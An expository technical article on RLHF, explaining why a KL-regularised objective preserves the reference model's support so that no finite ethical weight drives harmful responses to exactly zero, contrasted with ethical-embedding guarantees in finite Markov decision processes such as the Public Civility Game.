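# Support preservation under reward tilting and the limits of ethical guarantees from RLHF

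## What RLHF optimizes and what a hard guarantee would be

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions and ask people which of several responses they prefer. They fit a second model to those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the second model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) set out most of the parts that developers still use, and the release of ChatGPT made the method widely known.

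Safety was one of the early uses of RLHF. If people mark a kind of response as bad, training makes that kind rarer. But some systems must never give certain responses, and whether RLHF can guarantee this depends on the exact quantity that training maximizes. The usual objective cannot guarantee it, because any response the starting model could give remains possible after training, however large the finite penalty.

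### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained had 50,257 of them. At each step the model computes a real number z_k, called a logit, for every token k in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

P(token k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

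With three tokens and logits of 2, 0 and −5, the probabilities are about 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0008. The last probability is small but still positive, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

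Here π is the policy, which gives the probability of each response to each prompt. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens of probability 0.001 each make a response of probability one in a billion. A product of finitely many positive numbers is never zero. If a model gives every token a positive probability, its support, the set of responses with probability above zero, therefore contains every string of tokens up to the maximum length. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that this includes token strings that the model's own tokenizer would never produce. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that the probability of a sequence can still be astronomically small.

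The model is separate from the sampler that draws text from it. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes two common samplers that cut off the tail of the softmax. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Both give every other token a probability of exactly zero, so a deployed system can have a smaller support than the model inside it. But because these samplers remove tokens that are unlikely rather than harmful, they can still produce a harmful response made up of likely tokens.

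### The reference model and the reward model

The reference model, written π_ref, is the model from which RLHF starts. It stays fixed while the policy changes. It is usually the instruction-tuned model, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x,y). Developers fit it to comparisons, usually by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ to the gap between their rewards:

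P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a gap of 5 corresponds to 99.3%. No finite gap corresponds to certainty. Zhao shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so a reward of −10 can be interpreted only relative to the rewards of other responses to that prompt.

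The numbers also estimate something people disagree about. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### The objective

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

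E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses y that the policy itself produces. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm is natural, and a response with π(y|x) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

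Suppose only two responses exist, one safe and one harmful, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. If training lowers the harmful response's probability to 0.1%, the divergence is 0.001 × log(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.99), or about 0.0067. Other policies give the following values.

| Probability of the harmful response after training | KL divergence | Charge at β = 0.1 |
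|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1445 | 0.01445 |
| 1% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.00101 |

The penalty for removing the harmful response completely is finite and small. But the penalty would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to a response that had probability zero under the reference model, because the ratio inside the logarithm would be infinite. The penalty therefore allows the policy to remove responses from the reference model's support but not to add any.

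The penalty strength β controls how far the policy can move from the reference model to increase reward, with a larger β keeping it closer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried values between 0.01 and 0.05 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same objective but trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Its default β is 0.1, with 0.5 for a summarization task. These values mean little without the scale of the reward, since multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalizing the reward to mean 0 and variance 1. Some papers write the penalty strength as 1/β, so a large β in those papers means a weak penalty.

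Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the model's output varied and coherent, and to stop the policy from moving to responses on which the reward model is no longer reliable. Lambert calls it the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026. Nobody introduced the penalty to protect harmful responses, but it discourages departures from the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones.

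Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same objective, with a correctness check replacing the reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes this point and notes that practical algorithms only approximate the objective. A theorem about the exact maximizer therefore describes the target of training, which a given run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model.

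### One choice or many steps

RLHF usually treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt and returns a complete response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formalizes it with a finite set of possible responses and a reference policy that gives each of them a positive probability.

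Reinforcement learning problems are generally modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, often with later ones discounted. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Each action affects the next temperature. In standard RLHF, the response doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. Long conversations and tool use are exceptions, and developers can model them as multi-step processes.

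Writing a single response can also be described as an MDP, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the two descriptions interchangeably. In the PPO set-up of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the reward arrives at the last token, but every token has its own penalty, equal to β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so these log ratios sum to the log ratio for the whole response, and the total penalty is the same under both descriptions.

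The KL penalty separates RLHF from the finite MDPs in which a large enough ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical. The number of steps cannot be the difference, because a contextual bandit is an MDP with one step.

### The harmful set and four promises

A guarantee needs a stated rule or judge to decide which responses to a prompt x it should rule out. These responses form the harmful set H(x), whose probability, π(H|x), is the sum of their individual probabilities. The set may contain an enormous number of responses, each very improbable alone.

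The rule is hard to state. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT team first asked labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic sentence does damage in a chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity detector. The team switched to narrower criteria, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Any guarantee covers the set of responses that the rule picks out, which may not be the set its author intended.

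Once the set is fixed, the claim that a model "does not give harmful responses" can still mean four different things.

It can mean that π(H|x) = 0 for every prompt the claim covers. This is a hard guarantee, and nothing weaker counts as one.

A guarantee can mean that the probability of a harmful response to a prompt x, π(H|x), is at most some stated bound δ, such as one in a million. This is enough for many purposes, but the number of failures it permits grows with use. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a deployed model may answer billions of queries. At a rate of one in a million, every billion queries would produce a thousand harmful responses on average.

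A guarantee can mean that harm is low on average, with a cost assigned to each harmful response and the expected cost kept under a budget. But an average over prompts can hide concentrated failures. A model that fails only on one rare kind of query, but fails on it every time, has the same average as a model that fails 0.1% of the time on everything, if the rare kind makes up a thousandth of the traffic. Average reward is an even poorer guide, as an experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and counted a response as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. They limited responses to two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of a bad response exactly. Standard methods cut that probability quickly but then made little further progress, partly because they directly lower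 the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training goes on. The team's own method, which targets low-reward responses and lowers their probability, cut the total much further. Yet the average reward was nearly identical for all the methods.

Finally, the claim can mean that nobody saw a failure in testing, which describes only the sample tested. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time will get through 100 independent trials without a failure about 37% of the time, and one that fails once in a million will get through 10,000 trials about 99% of the time.

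If the tests use the same prompts and rule, a hard guarantee implies the other three. They do not imply a hard guarantee, except in one case. If every harmful response has a positive cost and no response has a negative one, an expected cost of exactly zero on a prompt means the probability of harm there is zero. Any cost budget above zero allows some probability of harm.

### The 1% example

Suppose the reference model responds harmfully to a prompt 1% of the time, so that π_ref(H|x) = 0.01, and that β = 0.1. The responses are equally good in every other respect, and the developer subtracts a penalty w from the reward of each harmful one. All the harmful responses then have the same reward, and so do all the safe ones. Changing the proportions within either group would increase the KL penalty without raising the expected reward, so we can treat each group as a single response and use the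 figures in the table above.

For a finite w to take the 1% to exactly zero, zero must beat every other probability, including one in a billion, so comparing it only with 1% does not settle whether this can happen. In that comparison, leaving the model as it is lowers expected reward by 0.01 × w, while removing the harmful responses altogether incurs a KL penalty of about 0.001, whatever the value of w. Complete removal is therefore better than no change once w exceeds about 0.1, and at w = 100 it means a loss of 0.001 instead of 1.

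## Choosing an ethical weight in a Markov decision process

In the 1% example without the KL penalty, a harmful response with probability p lowers the expected reward by p × w. Nothing offsets this loss, so the best value of p is exactly zero for any w above zero. If the harmful response also earned g more than the safe one on the agent's own task, any w greater than g would still make zero the best value of p.

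In a process with many steps, g is harder to find because the gain from a bad action may arrive much later, and its size depends on what the agent does in between. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that in any finite MDP that allows ethical behavior, the designer can choose an ethical weight large enough that every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also ethical. The paper calls this method ethical embedding and gives an algorithm for calculating the weight. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) adds a recipe for the ethical rewards and a shorter calculation of the smallest weight.

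### Splitting the reward

The method keeps the agent's task separate from ethics until the last step. The individual reward R₀ measures the task alone. The normative reward R_N is −1 for each norm an action breaks, whether by doing something prohibited or failing to do something required, and 0 otherwise. The evaluative reward R_E is positive for praiseworthy actions and 0 for all others.

The two ethical rewards come from an idea in moral philosophy that some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory. A list of norms alone would leave these acts out. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues score an action's praiseworthiness from −1 to 1 but turn only the positive scores into rewards. The agent therefore receives no penalty for an action that is blameworthy but permitted.

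Every policy has three values, V₀, V_N and V_E, each the expected sum of the corresponding reward over time. A policy is ethical if V_N = 0 and V_E is as high as any policy can make it. An agent that breaks no norm but passes up a praiseworthy act therefore does not follow an ethical policy. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest V₀ among the ethical policies, and the designer wants the agent to learn such a policy.

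The agent trains on the single reward R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), where w is the ethical weight. A policy's combined value is then V₀ + w × V_eth, where V_eth = V_N + V_E. The two ethical parts can share one weight. V_N cannot exceed 0 and V_E cannot exceed its maximum, so if some policy reaches both limits, every policy that maximizes V_eth also reaches both.

### The Public Civility Game

The standard example is a small grid on which two agents walk to their own destinations. Garbage blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can throw it aside, which is quick but hurts the right agent if the garbage hits it, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The right agent follows a fixed routine, apart from a 50% chance of standing still at the start. In the 2022 version, the left agent receives 20 at its destination and −1 at all other steps. Hitting the right agent brings a normative reward of −1, and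 using the bin brings an evaluative reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.7, so rewards lose 30% of their value with each step of delay.

The designer first computes the convex hull, which in this literature means the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. On a plot of V_eth against V₀, these policies are the corners of the upper right edge. A policy inside that edge is never optimal, so the designer can ignore it. The existing algorithm Convex Hull Value Iteration finds the hull without listing every policy. In the Public Civility Game, the hull contains three policies.

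| Policy | Behavior | V₀ | V_eth | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the garbage away with no regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | Never throws it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The published values can be reconstructed from the rewards and a discount factor of 0.7. An agent that receives −1 for n steps and then 20 has an individual value of 20 × 0.7ⁿ − (1 − 0.7ⁿ)/0.3, which is 4.67 for n = 3, 2.27 for n = 4 and 0.59 for n = 5. The Ethical policy therefore arrives two steps later than the Unethical one. Its ethical value of 0.24 is a single reward of 1 discounted over four steps (0.7⁴). The Regimented values lie halfway between (2.27, 0) and (0.59, 0.24), which would fit an agent that uses the bin in half of its episodes and puts the garbage aside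 harmlessly in the other half. Likewise, −0.5 would fit a policy that hits the other agent half the time.

Next, the designer picks out the two hull policies with the highest ethical values, here Ethical at 0.24 and Regimented at 0.12, and solves for the weight at which the better one wins:

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, so w > 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

The switch from Unethical to Regimented occurs where 4.67 − 0.5w equals 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 3.24 / 0.62, or about 5.2. The combined values at several weights are as follows.

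| w | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.03 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 7.1 | 1.12 | 2.282 | 2.294 |
| 20 | −5.33 | 3.83 | 5.39 |

A designer who compared the Ethical policy only with the worst one, Unethical, would set the weight too low. Ethical overtakes Unethical at about w = 5.5, but at w = 6 the agent's best policy is Regimented. The policy on the hull with the second-highest ethical value always sets the final threshold, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues need to compare only that policy with the Ethical one.

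At w = 7 the two best policies tie, so the weight must be greater than 7. The 2022 paper uses 7.1 to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original. The Ethical policy leads by 0.12w − 0.84, which is only 0.012 at w = 7.1, so a learner that stopped slightly short of the optimum could settle on Regimented. At w = 20 the lead is 1.56. Anyone who values the guarantee more than a small weight has good reason to go well above the minimum.

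To check the result, the team trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The agent had learned the Ethical policy after 5,000 iterations, and its values settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The paper reports a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical value of 2.4 for this run, but those numbers belong to the 2021 version of the game, in which the ethical rewards were 10 and −10 and the threshold was 0.7. On the 2022 scale they should be 7.1 and 0.24. Anyone who copies the setup with the 2022 rewards and a weight of 0.71 will make the Unethical policy optimal.

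### Why a finite weight is enough

The proof uses the fact that a finite Markov decision process has finitely many deterministic policies. A deterministic policy chooses one action in each state, so a process with 10 states and 4 actions in each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies.

Fix a starting state, and let π* be an ethical-optimal deterministic policy. Let ρ be any deterministic policy with a lower ethical value. Then π* has the higher combined value whenever

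w > [V₀(ρ) − V₀(π*)] / [V_eth(π*) − V_eth(ρ)]

The numerator is what the agent gains on its task by being unethical, and the denominator is the ethical shortfall. The shortfall is positive, so the fraction is finite. There are finitely many unethical deterministic policies, each with one such fraction, so there is a largest fraction. Any positive w above this threshold makes every unethical deterministic policy worse than π*. If the process can start in several states, the designer uses the largest of their thresholds.

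From a given starting state, the value of a stochastic policy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies. If its ethical value is below the maximum, at least one policy in that average is unethical and has a lower combined value than π*. None of the others has a higher combined value than π*, so the stochastic policy's combined value is also lower and it is not optimal. Every optimal policy is therefore ethical. Ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so the optimal ones are those with the highest V₀, which are the ethical-optimal policies.

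A finite ethical weight can rule out even random policies that are arbitrarily close to ethical. Suppose an agent follows the Ethical policy except in a fraction q of its episodes, when it follows the Regimented one. It gains 0.84q on its task and loses 0.12q in ethical value. Both amounts are proportional to q, so the threshold for the weight is 0.84/0.12 = 7 however small q is. Adding a KL penalty to the objective breaks this proportionality, and then no finite weight is enough, even in this game.

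The weight may still have to be very large. Suppose a faster route gains a car one unit in every episode but ends in a violation, with a penalty of 1, once in a million episodes. The average gain per episode is 1 and the average ethical shortfall is 0.000001, so the ethical weight must exceed one million. This problem arises when an action brings a reliable gain but does harm only occasionally. Rare opportunities to do wrong don't cause it, because the gain from taking them is just as rare.

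### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem applies only if at least one ethical policy exists. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* states this condition explicitly and links it to the ethical principle that "ought implies can". The condition is easy to overlook because the algorithm returns a weight even when no ethical policy exists. Suppose an agent can earn praise worth 3 only by breaking one norm, which carries a penalty of 1. Breaking the norm gives an ethical value of 2 and obeying it gives 0, so a larger weight makes the violation more attractive. No policy in this example has both V_N = 0 and the highest V_E, so the theorem does not apply. A designer can test the condition by solving the process for the evaluative reward alone and checking that some policy reaches the same V_E without a violation.

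The ethical reward also has to be right, which the theorem does not guarantee. For example, the agent is rewarded for using the bin. If it could take the garbage out and put it back, the policy with the highest V_E would do so over and over. Under the definition above, that policy would be ethical, and a policy that used the bin only once would not. Norms have the same weakness. The only norm in the game prohibits hitting the other agent, so there is no penalty for leaving the garbage in somebody else's way.

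Finally, the learner has to reach the optimum. Q-learning does so in a small finite process if it trains for long enough, and the agent can then take the action with the highest estimated value in each state. A neural network that samples its actions from a softmax can only approach the deterministic policy that the theorem describes.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that the agent can still break norms while it learns, though it receives a penalty for doing so. In the Public Civility Game, a Q-learning agent learns about the penalty for hitting the other agent only by hitting it. The agent also takes random actions some of the time to explore, so violations can continue if the designer leaves exploration on after training. These violations matter far more for a robot that learns among people than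 for an agent in a simulation.

### Several values in order of priority

Most real systems have to respect more than one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends ethical embedding to several values with a fixed order of priority, and shows that an autonomous vehicle behaves differently when the order changes. An earlier version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), contains a full proof and detailed measurements.

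The order is lexicographic, so it compares policies on the top value first and uses a lower value only to break ties on all the values above it. The agent's own task becomes one more value, called achievement, which may not come first.

The proof builds on the case of two objectives, where the sufficient weight is the largest ratio of task gain to ethical shortfall, plus a small margin. For three values, the designer first finds weights that put the lower two in the right order, then uses those weights to combine the two into a single reward. That leaves two objectives, the combined reward and the top value, so the two-objective argument applies again. Repeating this step covers any number of values.

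Weights found this way can be larger than necessary, so the algorithm computes the hull and then looks for the smallest weights by linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a sum under linear constraints. The weight on the agent's task stays at 1. The constraints require the ethical policy to beat every other policy on the hull by a small margin.

The smallest weights that work need not be larger for more important values, as a one-step example from the 2023 paper shows. Four actions score (8, 4, 3), (8, 1, −2), (2, 5, 3) and (−1, 5, 4), with the most important value listed first. The first action is the ethical choice, because it ties with the second on the top value and beats it on the next. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 give totals of 843, 808, 253 and −46, which reproduces the whole ranking. Equal weights of 1 give 15, 7, 10 and 8, which puts the other three actions out of order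 but still ranks the ethical action first. That is enough, because the designer only needs the best policy to come out on top.

In the vehicle example, a car has to reach its destination on a small map where two pedestrians move partly at random. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. The car receives 14 on arrival and −1 at other steps. It also receives −10 for running into a pedestrian and −10 for driving over a bumpy area. The hull contains 14 policies. The ethical policy has a task value of 6 and no penalties. The best policy for the task alone has a task value of 10, with −20 and −7.5 on the two ethical objectives. Weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety are enough to make the ethical policy optimal, and an agent trained with Q-learning converged to it. Safety has the highest priority but the smallest weight because its penalty is already large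 compared with what the car could gain by ignoring safety.

Computing the hull is the slowest step. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed it in 640 runs on artificial grids with two to nine values. The average times on grids with seven cells along each dimension were as follows.

| Number of values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
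| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each added value multiplies the number of states by seven, but the time grows faster, by factors of about 8, 14 and 25. Choosing the ethical policy and solving for the weights took a few thousandths of a second in each case. Of the 64 grid configurations, 13 took more than ten hours.

To make larger problems feasible, the same group has turned to approximation. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximate process for environments in which several agents learn at once. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) describes work in progress that uses deep reinforcement learning to put safety ahead of the task. Approximation weakens the proof because the calculation can miss the policy that sets the threshold. The weight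 may then be too low, and the error won't be visible in the result.

### Averages and single episodes

V_N and V_E are averages over episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, object that an agent can look ethical on average while its violations are concentrated in a few episodes. They name the 2021 work on ethical embedding as the closest to their own but disagree with its use of linear weights. With a linear reward, one violation in each of ten episodes receives the same total penalty as ten violations in one episode, so training does not favor either.

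Singh and colleagues ran their experiments in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. In the No Killing task, a violation means killing a harmless creature, which is an easy source of food. They compared three kinds of agent with similar average scores. The first trained with a fixed linear weight. The second used a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training to keep average violations within a budget. The third had the budget built into the score of each episode, so task reward counted only while the episode had at most one kill.

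| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode budget | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

This is good evidence against judging an agent by its average violation rate, but it does not refute the theorem. The normative reward is never positive, so a policy whose average is exactly zero breaks no norm in any episode that can occur. The objection does apply to the evaluative part, because a policy with the highest average praise may still do nothing praiseworthy in some episodes.

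It also applies in full when the weight is too small, as it was for the linear agent in the table. Its weight of 0.1 reduced the penalty for each kill from 10 to 1, while a kill added about 2.5 to the score. The agent killed at least one creature in 76% of its episodes, compared with about 1% for an agent that received the full penalty of 10. Nobody has computed the hull for Craftax, so it isn't clear whether the remaining 1% comes from a weight that is still too low or from a learner that stopped short of the optimum.

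Scoring each episode separately does not produce a hard guarantee either. Singh and colleagues say that no episode is certain to be clean, because the policy and the game both remain random. Their strictest agent, trained to tolerate no kills, still killed 6.4 times per million steps. Episodes lasted about 330 steps on average, so it killed roughly once every 500 episodes.

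## Why no finite weight removes a response under a KL penalty

In the Public Civility Game, an ethical weight above 7 makes every optimal policy ethical. If the objective also contains a KL penalty, no finite weight is enough to do this. The optimal policy then has an exact formula that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential, which can be extremely small but is never zero.

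### The tilted solution

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written as sums, the RLHF objective is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The maximizer is well known, and Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, derives it in a few lines. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums can share a single logarithm:

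−β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is never negative, but its values do not usually sum to 1 as probabilities must. Their sum is the normalizing constant:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the whole objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, because the KL divergence between two different distributions is positive (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the only maximizer. With the prompt x written explicitly, the solution is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), which is an exponential tilting of π_ref.

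The last form of the objective also means that maximizing reward minus the penalty is the same as minimizing the divergence from π*. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats π* as the target distribution that RLHF training approximates.

In the 1% example, a safe response has a reward of 0 and a harmful one has −w. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the odds of a harmful response by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. The harmful share falls from 1% to 0.000046%, about one response in 2.2 million.

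### The support stays the same

Suppose the set of possible responses is finite and every reward is finite. Then π* and π_ref have exactly the same support.

Training to the optimum cannot remove a response. If π_ref(y) is positive, then π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive too, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. Z is a finite sum of such terms, so it is positive and finite. Dividing π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) by Z gives π*(y), which is therefore positive too.

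A finite weight also cannot add a response outside the reference support. The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives such a response positive probability, so that policy's objective is minus infinity. The reference model does better, since its penalty is zero and its objective is its average reward. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this half of the result with the same comparison.

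The proof also gives a limit on how far a probability can move. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and the lowest reward for the prompt. Z is an average of the values exp(r(y)/β), so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. It follows that

exp(−Δ/β) ≤ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(Δ/β)

With Δ = 5 and β = 0.1, every response keeps at least 2 × 10⁻²² of its reference probability. Latham and Moharrami (2026) use a similar floor in a proof in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) lists the equal support and the bounded ratio as two properties that ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning lack. Without the KL penalty, the candidates for the best policy are usually deterministic, so one of them can give probability 1 to an action that another never takes.

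The result assumes that rewards are finite. This nearly always holds in practice because, as Huang points out, developers take great pains to stop reward models from returning minus infinity. Huang summarizes the result as showing that preference tuning shrinks the unaligned part of a model's output but does not eliminate it. That part may also be much larger for some prompts than for others. If the reference model responds harmfully to a prompt 99% of the time instead of 1%, the tuned model with the same w = 1 and β = 0.1 responds harmfully 0.45% of the time, nearly 10,000 times as often as in the 1% case.

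The other half of the theorem is that a response the reference model could never give stays impossible. This applies to harmful responses, even those the reward model mistakenly scores highly, but also to safe ones. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for an objective that rewards successful answers, the best policy on a prompt is the reference model itself if that model never succeeds or always does. If success means safety, a reference model whose responses to a prompt are all harmful will remain entirely harmful on that prompt at any weight. This never exactly holds for a softmax model, which gives every string some probability, but a refusal with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ needs an enormous reward before it appears.

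### More rewards, more rounds, more references

Adding an ethical reward to the task reward does not change the argument. Latham and Moharrami study an objective with two rewards, r₁ + λr₂, and its solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r₁(y)/β) exp(λr₂(y)/β) / Z

Each extra reward contributes one more positive factor. A larger weight makes the factor for a harmful response smaller. At β = 0.1, each additional unit of weight on a penalty of 1 divides the odds of that response by about 22,000, but no finite number of such divisions makes the odds zero. The same holds for the reward R₀ + w(R_N + R_E) from ethical embedding, and for any longer list of norms and values, if the weights are finite.

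Developers sometimes train in several rounds, each time making the latest policy the new reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with the same reward and penalty strength β have the same optimum as one round with penalty strength β/k. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.01, and this optimal policy has the same support as the first reference model. The equivalence applies only to the optimum. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference reached a significantly higher true reward than lowering β, which the authors attribute to the way optimization proceeds.

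Penalizing divergence from several reference models can remove responses. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the case where the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from several references. The solution is again a tilted distribution, but it starts from a weighted geometric mean of the references. A geometric mean is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, so the support contains only the responses that all the references can give. A reference that never gives harmful responses would therefore remove them at any ethical weight, but the developer would first have to build such a reference.

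### Why a trace always remains

Removing harm completely is cheap. Let p be the reference probability of the harmful set. If a policy drops that set and rescales the rest, every safe response becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The log ratio is then the same for all of them, and the KL divergence is

−log(1 − p)

If the reference model gives a harmful response with probability p, the smallest KL divergence from it for a policy that never does is −ln(1 − p). This is 0.01005 for p = 0.01, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. A harmless policy can therefore have a finite KL penalty as long as the reference model gives some safe response with nonzero probability.

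The obstacle is the slope of the KL divergence near zero. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the policy keeps. With the proportions inside each group unchanged, the divergence is

KL(s) = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

and its slope is

log(s/p) − log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

As s approaches zero, log(s/p) goes to minus infinity. So if a policy that never produces harmful responses starts producing them with a small probability, its KL divergence falls, and the smaller that probability is, the more the divergence falls per unit of probability. The ethical penalty rises by w per unit of probability, however small the probability is. The table shows how much the KL penalty falls per unit of probability in the 1% example at β = 0.1.

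| Harmful share s | Saving per additional unit of harm |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.23 |
| One in a million | 0.92 |
| One in a billion | 1.61 |
| One in a trillion | 2.30 |

The best policy sets the share so that the saving equals w. If w is 1, that share is 0.000046%, the same as in the tilted solution. Each thousandfold reduction in the share raises the saving by another 0.69, so the saving eventually exceeds any finite w.

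For any finite weight w, some positive probability of a harmful response gives a higher objective than zero. At w = 1, a policy that responds harmfully once in a billion times has a higher objective than one that never does. At w = 2, once in a billion is worse than never, but once in a trillion is better.

The best policy's advantage over a policy with no harm is tiny, though. It equals −β log(1 − s), or roughly β × s, where s is the probability that the best policy still gives to harmful responses. For w = 1 and β = 0.1, the advantage is less than 0.00000005. A developer could therefore insist on a policy with no harm and lose almost nothing on this objective. The theorem shows only that such a policy is never exactly optimal.

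### The Public Civility Game with a KL penalty

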